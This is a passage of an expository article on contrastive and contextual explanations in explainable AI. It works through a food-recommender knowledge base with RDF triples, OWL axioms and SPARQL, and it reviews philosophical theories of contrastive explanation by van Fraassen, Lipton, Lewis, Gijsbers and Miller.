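# Contrastive and contextual explanations, and how to query a knowledge base for them

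## Why-questions, knowledge bases and a running example

In most artificial intelligence research, an explanation now means an answer to someone's question, usually one that begins with "why". A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. A contextual explanation draws on circumstances outside the explicit inputs and output of the system that made the decision, such as the season or the person's health. Both come up in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. One way to produce them is to describe the situation in a knowledge base, a set of statements in a logical language, and query it for the answer.

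### What an explanation answers

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviews more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find what AI research could take from them. He adopts the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and takes his analysis of why-questions from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A why-question is a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. For example, "Why did the recommender propose soup?" presupposes that the recommender did propose soup. This presupposition is the explanandum, the thing to explain. The answer, say "because squash is in season", is the explanans, the thing that does the explaining. Miller calls the party who gives the answer the explainer and the party who receives it the explainee.

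The parties matter because almost any event has a long chain of causes, and explainers pick one or two based on what they believe the explainee already knows. An answer can therefore be true and still be no use to the person who asked. Miller adds that the explainee usually has an alternative in mind, which may be missing from the question.

"Why" is also ambiguous, a point Miller takes from Daniel Dennett. "Why are planets spherical?" is a question about the physics that made them so, while "Why are ball bearings spherical?" is about what the shape is for. Someone who asks a food recommender "Why this soup?" may want to know how the program arrived at the soup or what good it would do them to eat it. Someone deciding on dinner probably means the second.

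### Why explainable AI turned to the user's question

For a long time the field mostly answered the first. Later expert systems, the rule-based programs that came before today's machine learning, could typically answer What, Why and How questions about their own reasoning. Once machine learning took over, researchers concentrated on looking inside opaque models, for instance by finding which input features were most strongly associated with an output. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes the resulting routine of extracting the correct information from the model, putting it into a legible form, and assuming that the user will understand.

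Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) object in *Explanation Ontology* that accounts of this sort leave out the user's context and background knowledge, and so mostly suit experts and people debugging the model. Miller complains that model builders rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and are badly placed to judge what a lay user needs.

Some experiments support this worry. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) cites work in which greater transparency did not reliably help people detect a model's errors, and several studies in which explanations could make people rely more on the system's advice, even when it was wrong. These results count against the assumption that transparency brings understanding. They do not show that answering the user's actual question works better, which needs separate tests.

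The alternative is to start from the question. Chari and colleagues cite three questions that earlier researchers had added to the old What, Why and How: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed it, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions. *MetaExplainer* (2025), which presents a system that generates several types of explanation, reports the same preference from work with clinicians, who wanted explanations driven by questions and wanted more than one type. Chari and colleagues collected nine types from the literature and attached a typical question to each. The table gives example questions about food for each type.

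| Type of explanation | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case-based | What happened to other people who ate this? |
| Contextual | What about my situation now speaks for this dish? |
| Contrastive | Why this dish over that one? |
| Counterfactual | What would you suggest if I were pregnant? |
| Everyday | Why does this dish make sense? |
| Scientific | Which studies recommend it? |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if I ate it every day? |
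| Statistical | What share of people on this diet got better? |
| Trace-based | Which steps led to this recommendation? |

Only the trace-based question asks directly about the program's own steps.

### A soup and two questions

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute applied this scheme to food. Padhiar, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Modeling for Food Recommendation Explanations*, built the Food Explanation Ontology to explain the suggestions of Health Coach, an application that uses machine learning to recommend what to eat. One of their cases serves well as a running example. Health Coach recommends butternut squash soup. The user likes broccoli cheddar soup, but is allergic to broccoli. It is autumn, and butternut squash is available in autumn. The user might ask:

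1. Why should I eat this soup?
2. Why should I eat this soup rather than that one?

The ontology is separate from the recommender. Padhiar and colleagues treat the recommender as a black box and connect its output to reasons afterwards, an approach called post-hoc explanation. The squash being in season is therefore a reason to eat the soup, but the ontology cannot show whether Health Coach's learned model gave any weight to the season.

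### Writing the situation down

The standard way to write this story for a program is as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Santiago, flight, Arica". Triples that share a subject or object form a graph, with things as nodes and relations as labelled arrows between them. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines the details, including globally unique identifiers that distinguish Santiago de Chile from Santiago de Cuba across data sets. Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, note a practical advantage over ordinary database tables, which is that nobody has to decide the columns in advance. People can add new information as new arrows and leave out the arrows for missing information.

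Here is the soup case in ten triples.

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SystemA | proposes | ButternutSquashSoup |
| 2 | SystemA | isInSeason | Autumn |
| 3 | Autumn | type | Season |
| 4 | ButternutSquashSoup | type | Food |
| 5 | ButternutSquashSoup | hasIngredient | ButternutSquash |
| 6 | ButternutSquash | isAvailableIn | Autumn |
| 7 | BroccoliCheddarSoup | type | Food |
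| 8 | BroccoliCheddarSoup | hasIngredient | Broccoli |
| 9 | UserA | likes | BroccoliCheddarSoup |
| 10 | UserA | isAllergicTo | Broccoli |

This simplified version takes most of its relations from the documentation of the released ontology, Tetherless World's *Food Explanation Ontology*, with the names tidied (the original spells one of them "isAvailibleIn"). It adds the relation `proposes` and leaves out the cheddar. The release uses a different rival dish, a strawberry tart, for a user with a strawberry allergy; the broccoli soup appears only in the article.

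Triples 3, 4 and 7, unlike the rest, use the relation `type` to link an individual to its class. A class is a category, such as `Season` or `Food`, and an individual is a particular thing that belongs to one, such as `Autumn` or either of the two soups. All ten triples are about individuals, and logicians call a collection of such statements an ABox.

The other half of a knowledge base is the TBox, which holds axioms, general statements that apply to any individuals. The simplest is a subclass axiom, written C ⊑ D, which means that every C is also a D. In the food ontology, for example, every mushroom belongs to a class of foods from fungi, and everything in that class is a food. An equivalent-class axiom is stronger because it gives conditions that every member of a class meets and that make anything meeting them a member. For example, a breakfast recipe is defined as a recipe that someone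 has recommended for breakfast, so any recipe with that recommendation belongs to the class without anyone adding it.

Axioms can govern relations as well. The soup case needs these five, all from the released ontology:

- (a) `hasIngredient` is a sub-property of `hasCharacteristic`: if x has y as an ingredient, x has y as a characteristic.
- (b) `isAvailableIn` is a sub-property of `hasCharacteristic` too.
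- (c) `hasCharacteristic` is transitive: if x has characteristic y and y has characteristic z, then x has characteristic z.
- (d) `isAllergicTo` is the inverse of `isAllergenFor`.
- (e) Whatever is an allergen for someone is a food.

Some papers, including *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023), put axioms about relations in a third compartment, the RBox. It is simpler to count these axioms as part of the TBox.

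An ontology is a formal vocabulary of this sort, made up of classes, relations and the axioms about them. Ontologies are usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose logical core is a family of formalisms called description logics. People often use "ontology" loosely to include the individuals, and the released food ontology contains a sample user and a sample soup.

### What a reasoner adds

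A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from a knowledge base. From the triples and axioms above it proceeds like this:

- Triple 5 and axiom (a) give: ButternutSquashSoup hasCharacteristic ButternutSquash.
- Triple 6 and axiom (b) give: ButternutSquash hasCharacteristic Autumn.
- These two results and axiom (c) give: ButternutSquashSoup hasCharacteristic Autumn.

Nobody entered a connection between the soup and the season. It follows from what the soup contains and when squash is available.

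In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define exactly what it means for a statement to follow from a knowledge base in description logics. An interpretation is a possible way for things to be. It assigns an object to each individual name, a set of objects to each class and a set of pairs of objects to each relation. It satisfies C ⊑ D if the set for C lies inside the set for D, and it is a model of the knowledge base if it satisfies every statement in it. A statement follows from the knowledge base, or is entailed by it, when it holds in every model. Entailment involves no guesswork or probability, which is much of its appeal for explanation. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) note that every inference rests on explicit statements in the ontology and the data, but warn that with a realistic ontology people may still not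 see at once why a conclusion holds.

OWL axioms let a reasoner draw new conclusions from the data, rather than checking it the way a database rejects a date in the wrong format. Triple 10 and axiom (d) imply that broccoli is an allergen for UserA, and axiom (e) then implies that broccoli is a food, although no triple puts it in that class. A mistake in the ontology can therefore lead to strange conclusions. The released version declares `isAllergicTo` functional, meaning that each person has at most one value for it. If the knowledge base also lists a strawberry allergy for UserA, a reasoner will conclude that broccoli and strawberry are the same thing. It will report a contradiction only if the knowledge base also contains a statement that they are different.

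### Asking with SPARQL

To get something out of the graph one needs a query language, and for RDF the standard is SPARQL. The current standard is W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013); its successor, W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), was still a working draft in June 2026. The basic unit of a query is a triple pattern, a triple in which a variable, marked with a question mark, may stand in any position. The `WHERE` part lists the patterns to match, and `SELECT` names the variables to show. Leaving out the line that declares the abbreviation ":", a query for the characteristics of the squash soup has three lines:

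```
SELECT ?x
WHERE {
  :ButternutSquashSoup :hasCharacteristic ?x }
```

The query engine looks for every value of `?x` that turns the pattern into a triple in the graph. Each way of doing so becomes a row of the result:

| x |
|---|
| ButternutSquash |
| Autumn |

The same query returns an empty table when run on the ten original triples, because none of them contains the relation `hasCharacteristic` and plain SPARQL matches only triples that are present. The missing triples therefore have to be inferred, either before the query runs or while the engine answers it. Padhiar and colleagues inferred them beforehand. They ran the Pellet reasoner, which they chose because it copes well with large numbers of individuals, exported the ontology together with everything Pellet had inferred, and then ran their explanation queries. A companion W3C standard lets an engine take entailed triples into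 account while it answers.

### What the knowledge base leaves open

OWL works under the open-world assumption, so a statement missing from the knowledge base is treated as unknown rather than false. Hogan and colleagues illustrate this with a tourist board's graph that has no flight between Viña del Mar and Arica. A system that assumed its data was complete would conclude that no such flight exists, but under the open-world assumption there may be an unrecorded one.

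The definition of entailment gives the same result. Some models of the tourist board's graph contain the flight and others do not, so the graph entails neither the flight nor its absence. In the soup case, no triple gives a season for broccoli or records whether the user likes butternut squash, and a reasoner will draw no conclusion about either.

### The questions as data

The user's two questions have to go into the graph as well, since a query needs to know which dish to look up. The food ontology makes each question an individual and ties it to the dishes it mentions, which it calls parameters. In simplified form:

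| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | WhyThisSoup | hasParameter | ButternutSquashSoup |
| 12 | WhyThisSoupOverThat | hasPrimaryParameter | ButternutSquashSoup |
| 13 | WhyThisSoupOverThat | hasSecondaryParameter | BroccoliCheddarSoup |

None of the three includes the user's name or the season. In the second question, only the difference between two relation names now represents the contrast expressed by "rather than". If the soups in triples 12 and 13 were swapped, the graph would represent the opposite question, why anyone should eat the broccoli soup instead.

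## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

A difference between two relation names may or may not capture the contrast between the soups, depending on what a good answer to "why this soup rather than that one?" must contain. Philosophers worked on this problem mostly in the 1980s, and much AI work on contrast builds on theirs.

### One fact, several questions

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, traces the idea to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who in 1981 told a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs relative to a particular range of alternatives.

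The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not happen. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, uses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" to show how much a good answer depends on the foil. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate the apple rather than another fruit.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance

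The apple example comes from Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, who also treats explanations as answers to why-questions, and works out what such a question consists of. He identifies it with a triple, Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩:

- Pₖ is the topic, the proposition that the asker wants a reason for. It corresponds to the fact.
- X is the contrast class, a set of propositions that contains the topic and its alternatives.
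- R is the relevance relation, which settles what sort of thing counts as a reason.

In the soup case, the topic is the proposition that the system suggested the squash soup. The contrast class contains this proposition and the alternative, that the system suggested the broccoli soup. The relevance relation determines whether the user is asking how the program arrived at the squash soup or how the soup would benefit them.

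A direct answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives it asserts that the topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that A is true. It counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class. A why-question can therefore rest on a mistake. If the system had proposed both soups, the right response to "why this one rather than that one?" would be to point out that it proposed both.

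The question arises only if the background knowledge in the conversation, which van Fraassen calls K, implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. K must also leave open at least one relevant reason, but it does not have to contain the answer.

He is less sure how to rank answers. One test is how probable A is, given what people already accept. Another is how far A favours the topic over its alternatives, which it can do even while making the topic less probable. Suppose ten possible outcomes each have a probability of 0.099 and all the others have almost none. After the answer, the outcome that actually occurred has a probability of 0.090, and its nine rivals have dropped to almost nothing. A third test is whether a better answer makes A irrelevant. If a university rejects Janet, "because she is a woman" seems to explain the rejection when the overall admission rate for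 women is lower. It becomes irrelevant once we learn that each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and that Janet applied to one that rejects most people.

### The objection that anything goes

Van Fraassen wanted his theory to solve an old puzzle about explanation. One can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the position of the sun, and one can also calculate the height from the shadow. Most people think only the first calculation explains anything. Van Fraassen replies with a story in which a man builds a tower to exactly the height at which its shadow will cover a certain terrace every evening. In that context, the length of the shadow does explain the height of the tower.

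Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, object that this makes explanation too easy because the definition of the triple puts no restriction on R. In their example, R is astral influence, and a true description of the positions of the planets qualifies as an answer to why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year. More generally, for any two true propositions there will be some context in which one is the only explanation of the other.

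Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this charge misreads van Fraassen. Elsewhere in his 1980 book, he says that accepted science determines which factors are candidates for relevance, and that the interests of the person asking then select among them. Astral influence is not part of accepted science, so a scientist should reject the Kennedy question and need not assess answers to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also holds that the charge misunderstands the role of context in the theory.

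The reply answers the charge that anything goes, but the restriction it relies on comes from outside the triple. Lloyd and Anderson accept this, and argue that our best theories are the only means we have of finding out which relations are objective. Salmon wanted something firmer. The issue matters in practice for anyone building a knowledge base, because somebody has to decide in advance which relations can supply a reason. In the food ontology, the axioms that place `hasIngredient` and `isAvailableIn` under `hasCharacteristic` are such decisions.

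*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) opposes the view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that context selects. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes only that "why" and "because" communicate some relation of dependence, typically a causal one. It derives several familiar features of explanation, including some that earlier theorists wrote into their definitions, from how speakers choose what to tell listeners.

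### A cause that makes the difference

Van Fraassen's triple does not specify what form the reason A should take when the asker wants a cause. *Causal Explanation* (1986), by the philosopher David Lewis, defines explaining an event as providing information about its causal history. Such histories are enormous. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash, and each of these has causes of its own. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the driver may agree on the whole history and differ only about which part matters for their purposes.

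In the question "why P rather than Q?", Q is the foil, and it narrows down which causes of P to cite. Lewis's rule was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, he visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash invited him. That invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. He also wanted to be among friends, but he had friends in Oxford too, so that wish does not explain why he went to Monash instead.

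Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a counterexample to this rule. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still passes the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Comparing kinds of cause instead of particular causes does not solve the problem. If Lewis travels only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the revised rule would exclude the Monash invitation even when it was the only one he received.

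Lipton published his own proposal, the difference condition, in 1990. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". The history of not-Q is the actual course of events that ended without Q, whereas Lewis had asked about an imaginary course that ended with Q. On Lipton's account, the Monash invitation explains the choice if and only if Oxford sent no invitation.

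His main example concerns two men. Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Why Smith rather than Jones? The steps are as follows:

1. Find a cause of the fact. Smith had untreated syphilis, which was a cause of his paresis.
2. Find the corresponding event on the other side. This would be untreated syphilis in Jones.
3. Check whether that event is missing. Jones never had syphilis, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast.

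Now suppose Jones also had untreated syphilis. Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, and it is still right to mention it to someone who asks only why Smith fell ill. But it cannot explain why Smith fell ill and Jones did not, because Jones had it too, so the explainer has to look for something else.

The same reasoning applies to explanations that seem to compete. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine rather than another country that also had a drought, but the Indian government's failure to store food may. Hilton (1991) applies the point to the American decision to drop the atomic bomb. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for dropping the bomb. But the two countries would also have been at war in the imagined case where the United States did not drop it, so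 the war does not explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than not.

Another philosopher, Hesslow, had turned a similar idea into a test in the 1980s, which Miller sets out. Take an object *a*, a property E that it has, and a reference class R of objects to compare it with. A cause C explains why *a* has E, relative to R, if and only if both of these hold:

- for every object *x* in R, if C had been true of *x*, then *x* would have had E;
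- if C had not been true of *a*, then *a* would not have had E.

Suppose a barn burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, and R contains ordinary barns. The cigarette meets the conditions because it would have set the other barns alight too, and this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first condition because the other barns contain oxygen and did not burn.

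### Foils that could have happened too

When we ask why Smith rather than Jones had paresis, the foil is compatible with the fact, because both could have had it. Before Lipton, most writers assumed that fact and foil exclude each other, as they do when someone asks why Johnson rather than Christie won a race. On that assumption, we can answer by explaining why P happened and noting that P ruled out Q. This method fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting it. Lipton adds that the method does poorly even with races. It would give the same explanation of Johnson's win whichever rival we asked about, yet altitude might explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why Johnson beat Williams, if Williams also runs well at altitude.

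Lipton explains why someone interested in Smith would compare him with Jones. People often want to know what would have been different about Smith's past if he had not fallen ill. That question runs backwards, from effect to cause, and usually has no definite answer, because there are so many ways of not falling ill. The comparison with Jones makes it more definite by holding fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities the asker doesn't know about. The question becomes how Smith's past would have had to differ given those similarities.

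A contrastive explanation is often more useful than a complete one. If a car is belching black smoke, a full list of the conditions that produce the smoke will include many that also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might only stop the car. An answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is much more likely to identify the part that needs repair.

### Problems with the condition, and the two soups

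Lipton acknowledges several difficulties with his account. One is what "corresponding" means. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence does not help to explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Another arises when only one actual case exists. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature did not rise. Lipton suggests that adding a counterfactual element might cover such cases, but leaves the details open. He also leaves open what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways, some favoring the fact and others the foil.

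The soup example has much the same problem. Butternut squash is in season, but the triples give no season for broccoli, so the season cannot yet count as a difference between the dishes. The allergy is a difference, but it is a reason against the broccoli soup, present in the foil's case and absent from the fact's, whereas Lipton's condition starts from a cause of the fact. An answer could instead cite the absence of broccoli from the squash soup, if the knowledge base can establish that. The user also likes the broccoli soup, which favours the foil. An answer that left this out could still meet the condition, although the user might wonder why it didn't mention their preference.

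This application also differs from the theory. Lipton's condition concerns causes, but the ontology is separate from Health Coach, so it can provide only a difference in recorded reasons.

### Splitting the question in two

In 1988, Temple denied that contrastive questions need a theory of their own. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" assumes that P is true and Q is not, and Temple took the question to mean "why P and not-Q?" Ruben had also treated contrastive explanations as conjunctions a year earlier, and Carroll later argued that the question breaks down into "why P?" and "why not Q?" This position is appealing because, if it is right, a theory of ordinary explanation would also cover contrastive questions.

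Gijsbers closely examines Lipton's best-known counterexample, a trip to the theatre. Lipton went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, and his preference for contemporary plays explains that choice. It may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, since it gives no reason for going out at all. If it doesn't, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" need not answer "why P?", so the two questions are different.

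Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*, and that it would be implausible to deny it. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, because a preference only ranks options against each other. Someone who dislikes contemporary plays but loathes older ones still prefers contemporary plays, and that preference does not help explain why they went to the theatre.

He thinks the contrastive question is easier to answer because "rather than *Candide*" lets the person answering assume that the evening would involve one of the two plays. The plain question doesn't allow that assumption. A defender of the conjunctive view could add the assumption to the theory, but once both sides grant "either P or Q", and the two exclude each other, a reason for P is already a reason for not-Q, so only one thing is left to explain.

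This also gives him a rule for comparing questions. Making the fact less specific or the foil more specific never makes a contrastive question harder to answer. For example, explaining why someone went to a play rather than reading a particular novel is easier than explaining why they went to *Jumpers* rather than reading anything.

The conjunctive view is more plausible for compatible foils. On Gijsbers's analysis, the question about Smith and Jones contains two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. The generalisation that untreated syphilis leads to paresis answers both, but the explainer has to apply it twice. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. Each of the two questions is still contrastive, so splitting the original question does not remove contrast from the explanation.

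The argument from *Jumpers* applies to someone choosing between two dishes. A user who asks "why this soup rather than that one?" has already accepted that dinner will be one of the two, so the answer need not justify having soup at all.

### Are all why-questions contrastive?

Gijsbers thinks it best to treat all why-questions as contrastive. When there is no specific foil, "why P?" can always be rephrased as "why P rather than not-P?", so a single theory covers every case. Lewis kept plain and contrastive questions separate.

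Lipton threatens the unified view by arguing that a contrastive question can be harder than the plain one. That Kate wrote a good essay may explain why she won a prize, but to explain why she rather than Frank won it, we must add that her essay was better than his. If Lipton is right, "why P?" cannot mean "why P rather than not-P?", because by Gijsbers's rule the latter is never easier than "why P rather than Q?". Gijsbers answers that if others wrote or might have written good essays, the quality of Kate's is relevant to her win but does not explain it.

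His answer is persuasive, but the rewording alone achieves little. "Rather than not-P" covers every way P might have failed to happen, and this is the vagueness that Lipton thinks a specific foil removes. Miller's survey includes a more substantive claim, that askers usually have a particular alternative in mind. This claim is empirical, and psychologists have run experiments on how people supply an unstated foil.

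### Contrasts of property, object and time

Foils also differ in where they come from. In 2002, van Bouwel and Weber divided explanatory questions into four types, which Miller reproduces. The examples here apply those four types to the food recommender.

| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does *a* have property P? | Why did UserA get the squash soup as a recommendation? |
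| Property contrast | Why does *a* have P rather than Q? | Why did UserA get the squash soup rather than the broccoli soup? |
| Object contrast | Why does *a* have P, while *b* has Q? | Why did UserA get the squash soup, while UserB got the broccoli soup? |
| Time contrast | Why does *a* have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why did UserA get the squash soup today, but a salad in June? |

A property contrast compares the fact with an imaginary foil that is incompatible with it, while object and time contrasts compare two events that both happened. Ylikoski, whom Miller follows here, reserves the word "foil" for the imaginary alternative and calls the second actual event a surrogate, because it stands in for what might have happened in the first case. The distinction affects how an answer is produced, because the reasons behind UserB's recommendation may already be on record, but the reasons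 that would have led to a different recommendation for UserA have to be worked out.

Miller argues that people ask AI systems about surrogates. In a study of intensive-care clinicians who used AI-driven diagnosis, some wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but possibly a different diagnosis. As of 2021, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions.

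### Miller's definitions on a small classifier

Miller defines these ideas exactly using structural causal models, which Halpern and Pearl had used to define causes. Such a model M has exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. A setting **u** of the exogenous variables therefore determines the values of all the endogenous variables, and Miller calls the pair (M, **u**) a situation.

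His example is a program that identifies arthropods in images from five features:

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If an image matches no row, the output is Unknown.

The definitions build on Halpern and Pearl's notion of an actual cause. Roughly, a setting of some variables is an actual cause of an outcome if both hold in the situation, if certain other values of those variables would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller part of the setting meets these conditions. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause. When the program outputs Bee, each of the five features is an actual cause by itself, because changing any one of them is enough to change the output.

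Now take a question of the form "why φ rather than ψ?" A contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, two different settings of the same variables, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of the fact φ in the actual situation.
2. The foil ψ is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
4. The two settings have no value in common. This is Lipton's difference condition.
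5. X is maximal, so that no larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

Why did the program output Bee rather than Fly? Both rows have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so condition 4 excludes those features. Two pairs remain, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. The image shows a stinger and four wings, while a fly would need no stinger and two wings. The six legs are a cause of the output, but they don't explain why it was Bee rather than Fly, just as the syphilis that Smith and Jones share doesn't explain the difference between them.

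If the foil is Beetle instead, the answer also includes the number of eyes, because in this table bees have five and beetles have two. The image, the program and the output stay the same.

Miller also uses the example against Temple. Someone who has seen only the wings cannot give the full cause of the output Bee but can still explain why it is Bee rather than Fly, so the question cannot require complete explanations of both why it is Bee and why it is not Fly. Miller admits that this example is less clear-cut than the trip to the theatre, because in a table this small one could work out the other features from the wings.

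He then proves that switching all the contrastive variables to their foil values makes the foil true and the fact false. Switching only some of them isn't enough. In the table, removing the stinger alone gives Unknown, because an image with four wings and no stinger matches no row. Removing the stinger and changing the wings to two gives Fly.

Questions of the form "why φ here but ψ there?", which he calls bi-factual, compare two actual situations. X = x must be a partial cause of φ in one, and X = y a partial cause of ψ in the other. Again the settings must not overlap and X must be maximal. For one image of a bee and another of a fly, the result is the same two pairs, with no need to construct a hypothetical case. If the program itself changed between the two runs, a more general definition lets the answer cite the functions that changed. This definition also covers the question of why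 the output stayed the same after an update.

A contrastive cause becomes a contrastive explanation only relative to what a person knows. Miller represents the person's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible, and requires the explanation to tell them something they were unsure of. Suppose the program outputs Unknown for a picture of a spider with one leg missing, and someone who does not know the number of legs asks why the program did not output Spider. The explanation is the pair ⟨7 legs, 8 legs⟩.

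Miller claims that such definitions are consistent and behave as philosophers have said contrastive explanations should, but not that they can be proved correct. The definitions describe the program rather than the animals, since the number of legs determines the program's output but does not make anything a spider. They also assume an explainer with complete knowledge of the model. Health Coach offers no such model, so nobody can compute these pairs for its recommendations. An earlier proposal by Kean (1998) starts instead from a knowledge base in propositional logic and looks for assumptions that would account for an observation. Recent work translates Lipton's condition into description logic.

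### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Miller calls his "rather than" questions counterfactual because the foil never happened. This label can be confusing, since "counterfactual explanation" usually means an answer to "what would the output have been if the input had been different?" Suppose Health Coach would have proposed the broccoli soup to a user without the allergy. Telling the allergic user this would be a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a changed input and the resulting output. A contrastive explanation would state the difference between the options, namely that the broccoli soup contains something the user is allergic to and the squash soup does not.

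One can often derive a counterfactual explanation from a contrastive one. Miller's theorem guarantees this for his classifier, where changing both the stinger and the wings turns Bee into Fly. Going from counterfactual to contrastive is less reliable. For example, the question "What would you suggest if I were pregnant?" has no foil, and the answer may be the same soup. A comparison between two real users can be contrastive without any hypothetical case.

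Miller complains that most AI papers on "why not?" questions offer counterfactual solutions without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. He concedes that getting from the solution to the difference may be trivial for an algorithm, but thinks this step is crucial for the people reading the result, which he says needs research with users. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the problem, since different groups have used "pertinent negatives", "fault lines" and "foils" for much the same thing.

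Some machine-learning researchers use "contrastive" more narrowly still, for a smallest set of features whose change would alter the output, and this doesn't require anyone to name a foil. For an image of a bee in Miller's table, each of the five features is such a set, because changing any one of them would change the output from Bee. A bee with seven legs, for example, is classified as Unknown. Someone who asked why the program chose Bee rather than Fly could therefore receive the answer "because it has six legs", which is equally true of a fly.

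## Contextual explanation: what lies outside the system's inputs and output

"Contextual" has an even less settled meaning in explanation research than "contrastive". "Context" may mean the user's circumstances, the occasion on which someone asks a question, or a set of medical guidelines. The term "contextual" came from computing research on devices that respond to their surroundings.

### Context before explanation

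In 1994, Schilit and Theimer introduced the term "context-aware" for software that adapts to its location, to the people and objects nearby, and to changes in them. A few years later, in *Understanding and Using Context*, Dey argued that the existing definitions of context did not help developers with unfamiliar cases. Some definitions listed examples, such as location and nearby people, but left open whether anything else counted. Others only gave a synonym, such as "environment" or "situation".

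Dey defined context as any information that helps to describe the situation of an entity. An entity is a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. For a mobile guide to indoor tours, he counted the user's companions as context because the sites they visit may also interest the user, but he excluded the weather because it makes no difference indoors. He called a system context-aware if it uses context to give the user information or services relevant to the user's task. *Context Awareness and Mobile Devices* repeats Dey's definition of context and extends it to the environment around the user and the application.

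Dey treats context as input to an application. He thought people had poor means of giving input to computers, and he wanted sensors to supply the missing information. If a tour guide application detects that a user has companions and changes its suggestions, it has used their presence as an input, even though nobody typed it in.

Product designers used "context" more broadly. *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines the context of use as the users, their tasks, their equipment, and the physical and social environments in which they use a product. A design team writes this down early, including the users' skills, habits and preferences, to guide its decisions and later evaluate the product. The 2019 edition of the successor standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Ergonomics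 of Human-System Interaction* (2023), adds goals and counts the cultural and organisational surroundings as part of the environment. Context in this sense describes a product's intended users and settings, rather than one user's circumstances at a particular time.

### The definition, clause by clause

Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) included contextual explanations in a widely reused list of nine explanation types in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*. They compiled the list from a literature review while developing health assistants that could explain themselves, and the Explanation Ontology later encoded it. Contextual explanations, they write, draw on information about things "other than the explicit inputs and output". This information can concern the user, the situation or the broader environment, and it must have "affected the computation".

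They add that the system has to be context-aware, and quote a list of what this can involve: the user's tasks, significant attributes of the user, and the organisational, technical and physical environments. The items match headings in a technical report on human-centred design (ISO, 2000). In their sample question, a doctor asks a system what broader information about the situation "prompted you to suggest this recommendation now".

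Each part of the definition raises a problem.

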